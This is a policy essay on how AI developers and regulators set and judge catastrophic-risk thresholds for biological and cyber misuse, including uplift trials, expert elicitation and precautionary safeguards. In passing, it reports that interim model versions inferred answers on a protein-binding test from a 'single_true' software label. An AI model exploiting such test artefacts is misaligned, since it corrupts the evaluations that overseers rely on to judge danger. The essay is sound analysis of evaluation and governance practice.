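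The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. If a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses and to share the most worrying attack routes with policymakers. The much stronger security standard is only an industry-wide recommendation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, someone at the company expects some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy.

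### What the law requires

Governments have mostly asked developers to write down their own thresholds and follow them. GovAI describes these company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

California's law requires the largest developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and New York's law is similar. Neither state tells developers to use exercises, threat modelling or expert elicitation. Under California's law, a risk can qualify as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI sets its own bar for severe harm far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California and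 the EU. Anthropic also keeps separate documents for legal compliance.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to model how serious harms could come about, estimate their probability and severity, and define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities. The code's suggested methods include expert interviews and panels, forecasting, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations, but it doesn't name tabletop exercises or wargames. A developer could probably present an exercise as an expert panel. The code also accepts qualitative estimates, so a developer may report a risk as "moderate" without giving a number.

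### Choosing the threats

Expert discussion most clearly influences which threats companies test. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it developed its views on biological and chemical weapons by consulting experts, including Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. A workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also informed its threat models. Anthropic prioritises biological agents that could cause a pandemic over chemical weapons, because a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable harm, which would give the authorities chances to intervene.

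OpenAI also takes advice from the Forum, as well as from academics, independent specialists and the US government. It regularly tests for a danger only if the harm meets five criteria, which were partly inspired by Meta's framework. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible.

A tabletop exercise can help with OpenAI's first criterion, plausibility, which a harm meets if someone can identify a causal path to it from frontier AI. The Munich participants did roughly this, but without a comparison they could not show that the harm was new. In its framework, Meta commits to periodic threat-modelling exercises in which experts work out how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe.

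Discussion suits this stage because researchers cannot run a trial on a threat that nobody has thought of. But the companies draw on the same small group of specialists who worked on the planning studies. OpenAI, for example, still uses questions that Gryphon Scientific helped write. If these specialists overlook a threat, both companies may not test for it.

A company can also leave a well-known threat out of its risk thresholds. Anthropic, for example, has no separate threshold for misuse of its models for cyberattacks. Yet according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit weaknesses in critical software pushed cyber risk to the top of the US AI policy agenda.

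### Turning words into numbers

Experts also help decide what score on a harmless test would suggest a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three new tests of biological design whose provisional cut-offs came partly from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored an R² of 0.40, below the cut-off of 0.60, at which predictions account for 60% of the variation in laboratory measurements.

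OpenAI has used expert elicitation to set cut-offs for its tests, but a carefully chosen cut-off doesn't make a test valid. For an older test, OpenAI surveyed 20 experts and set the cut-off at 30%. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some interim versions of the model used a software label containing "single_true" to infer that exactly one protein would bind.

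Other cut-offs come from measuring experts' performance instead of asking for their opinions. OpenAI's cut-off on a set of virology troubleshooting questions is 31%, which only about a fifth of 36 virologists reached. Astra scored 56%. Using expert scores makes the cut-off less arbitrary, but someone still has to judge whether a model that outscores virologists on written questions would help a novice in a laboratory.

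In the trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic set the threshold for stronger safeguards at a score 2.8 times the control group's. The control group scored 25% and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. The 63% had a stated margin of 13 percentage points, so the result is compatible with ratios from about 2 to 3, even before allowing for chance in the control group, which had ten people at most. If the control group had scored 22%, the same score with AI would have crossed the threshold.

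### Who decides that a model has crossed?

OpenAI starts with automated tests, whose results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study, and then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders based on "holistic judgment". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on the published risk assessment. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

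Judgement matters most for novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, lists the weaknesses that counted against the model. Mythos Preview chose complicated plans over practical ones and could not distinguish workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. Anthropic again decided that the later Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

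A survey about a different threshold, for AI that automates research, shows how fragile such judgements can be. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no, and recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. If 15 randomly chosen employees had all said no, as many as 18% of the whole staff could still have disagreed. Explaining changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that ruling out this threshold requires assessments "more subjective than we would like".

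Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists tabletop exercises or wargames as evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, and none of the decisions described here cites one. An experimental wargame run with and without AI could in principle inform these decisions by showing how AI changes the number of attempts, but this has only been proposed.

### From uplift to outbreaks

A company can't work out the risk from uplift alone, because most of the steps that lead to harm lie outside the trial. Parry and colleagues asked the 77 people who had forecast the Active Site result to convert uplift into risk as well. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

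The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 that found a much larger effect. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

These numbers fit a simple model in which a third of the original 0.3% risk comes from people like the novices and rises in proportion to their success. The other 0.2%, which would include many laboratory accidents, stays the same. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would then raise the total risk to 0.7% (5 × 0.1% + 0.2%), only a little more than double. A tenfold uplift would raise it to 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and the model leaves out any increase in attempts.

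The forecasters disagreed far more about the initial risk than about how much uplift would increase it. The middle half of their original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A forecaster who started at 0.005% could multiply the risk by five and still end up 40 times lower than one who started at 1% and expected no uplift. Of the 65 who answered again after the real trial result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

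The answer also depends on which result researchers ask forecasters to imagine. The same institute's earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), found that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The institute reported in 2025 that a model had already done so. Yet forecasters in the later Active Site survey still started from 0.3%. The two groups and their questions differed, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But a government that had relied on the first study would have acted on a risk five times as high as the later survey's starting estimate.

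A few other risk models use numbers from experts. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues built nine models in which experts estimated how a given test score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. They also had language models imitate experts, which is inexpensive but raises the same doubts as using models to play attackers. To support the view that AI could materially increase the likelihood of biological attacks, Anthropic cites a GovAI paper on converting test results into estimates of bioterrorism risk, while noting the great uncertainty in the methods. The citation shows that a risk model can inform a company's risk assessment, but Anthropic's thresholds don't specify a maximum probability of an attack.

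### How much should a finding change anyone's mind?

A finding is strong evidence of uplift if it is much more likely when the uplift is real than when it isn't. In an invented example, officials think there is a 20% chance that a model gives dangerous uplift. They hold a tabletop exercise, and the participants call an AI-enabled attack plausible. Participants would say this 95% of the time if the uplift were real, but also 85% of the time if it weren't, because the scenario is frightening and the organisers wrote it to be believable.

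Out of 1,000 such cases, the uplift is real in 200, and participants call the attack plausible in 190 of them. In the other 800 cases, they do so in 680. The officials' belief should therefore rise to 190 out of 870, or about 22%. A good trial would tell them much more:

| Method | Positive finding if uplift is real | Positive finding if it isn't | Belief after a positive finding | Belief after a negative finding |
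|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% |
| Trial | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

The officials would learn more if the participants rejected the scenario, because participants rarely do. An exercise that allows them to reject it is therefore more valuable, even if most groups never do.

If the officials treated ten positive exercises as independent evidence, their belief would rise from 20% to about 43%. That would be a mistake if the same specialists had written all ten exercises, as it would be with military games.

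### Two ways to be wrong

How sure officials need to be depends on what each mistake would cost. If *F* is the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *M* is the harm that safeguards would have prevented, they should act when the probability of dangerous uplift exceeds:

F / (F + M)

If acting needlessly is as bad as missing a real danger, they should act when the probability of danger is above 50%, and only a positive trial, of the findings in the table, would raise it that far. If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad, they should act above 4.8%. Their estimate before the exercise, 20%, is already above that threshold, and even a negative trial would lower it only to 5%. The tabletop exercise doesn't change the decision in either case.

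A vivid scenario can still lead officials to act too soon, as Dark Winter may have done with smallpox vaccination. Safeguards against misuse also hinder legitimate biology. Anthropic had to allow one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its automatic filters. Governments may also improvise. According to SecureBio, officials worried that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, and the US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted its restrictions.

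Waiting for proof has its own risks, because the models change faster than researchers can test them. METR's Righetti notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the Active Site trial. Some people also try to misuse the models in the meantime. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes attempted biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, though these attempts do not show that AI gave anyone uplift.

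### When a company can't rule it out

Some companies deal with this by reversing the burden of proof. In October 2024, Anthropic began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 fell below the 2.8 cut-off in the planning trial, but Anthropic applied stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

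OpenAI also builds caution into its scoring. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the cut-off of 80%. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted as correct the questions that Astra had refused to answer or had answered only partly for safety reasons. Astra exceeded the cut-off on three of the four tests for the High threshold, so OpenAI treated it as High "precautionarily", but added that laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion.

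On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. As a precaution, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and released it with stronger protections. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, the model would have been under weaker security in the meantime.

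Nobody has confirmed the biological decisions in this way, although more than a year passed between GPT-5 and Astra. Confirming them is harder because a biological attack also requires physical work. For that reason, SecureBio expects dangerous biological ability to appear as a spectrum of uplift rather than a single clear line.

Critics of precautionary rules reasonably object that almost no finding would ever justify removing the safeguards. In the invented example, even a negative trial was not enough. Precaution can also reduce the evidence available. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required stronger safeguards for all models of similar or greater ability, and it reserves this type of uplift trial for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This saves money, but researchers learn less about the models that matter most.

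Another objection is that waiting may be less dangerous than it sounds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse happens. Anthropic's record of disrupted attempts gives this some support. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled the filters and the logging for contractors' conversations. Anthropic later searched all the affected traffic and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, 757 of them from its own teams. Most or all of these may have been legitimate testing, but the company could not have noticed misuse in this traffic at the time.

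Anthropic does not apply the strictest rule to every threshold. It treats Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons, even though it thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Its current policy depends on whether the company *believes* that a model has crossed. Someone who puts the probability of dangerous uplift at 22% would not believe that, but could not rule it out either. Whether the standard is belief or ruling out can therefore affect the decision more than any evidence from an exercise. The choice makes less practical difference in this case, because Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for the later Fable 5.1, despite judging that it had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold either.

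### Trials every six months

METR's Righetti proposes twice-yearly trials that would let companies correct precautionary decisions. If a trial found that the quicker tests of each new model had underestimated the danger, the company would strengthen its safeguards. AI companies could jointly fund the trials, or government AI safety institutes could run them.

A trial the size of Active Site's could detect the kind of uplift the forecasters imagined. By the formula used earlier for repeated games, researchers need about 46 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, and Active Site had more than 70. Like the first trial, a trial of that size would probably still miss a doubling.

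Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot add safeguards to every copy if a trial finds a problem six months later. The proposal also assumes that the risk between trials is tolerable. The Active Site design covers only novices doing known laboratory work. Righetti expects trials of expert teams working on new weapons to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

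Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Developing the filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months, so a company that waited for a worrying result would have to delay its next model or release it with untested protections. Using the filters early also gives the company time to reduce the number of harmless questions they block. A plausible scenario may therefore be enough reason to start building safeguards, but Righetti wants better evidence for deciding when they must work reliably.

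Companies could also agree beforehand which results would trigger stronger safeguards, as Righetti suggests. They could set conditions for relaxing safeguards too. For example, a company might promise to loosen its filters if two large trials in a row ruled out a rise of more than 5 points in novices' success. That would answer the critics' complaint that precaution never ends, but only for the models in those trials.
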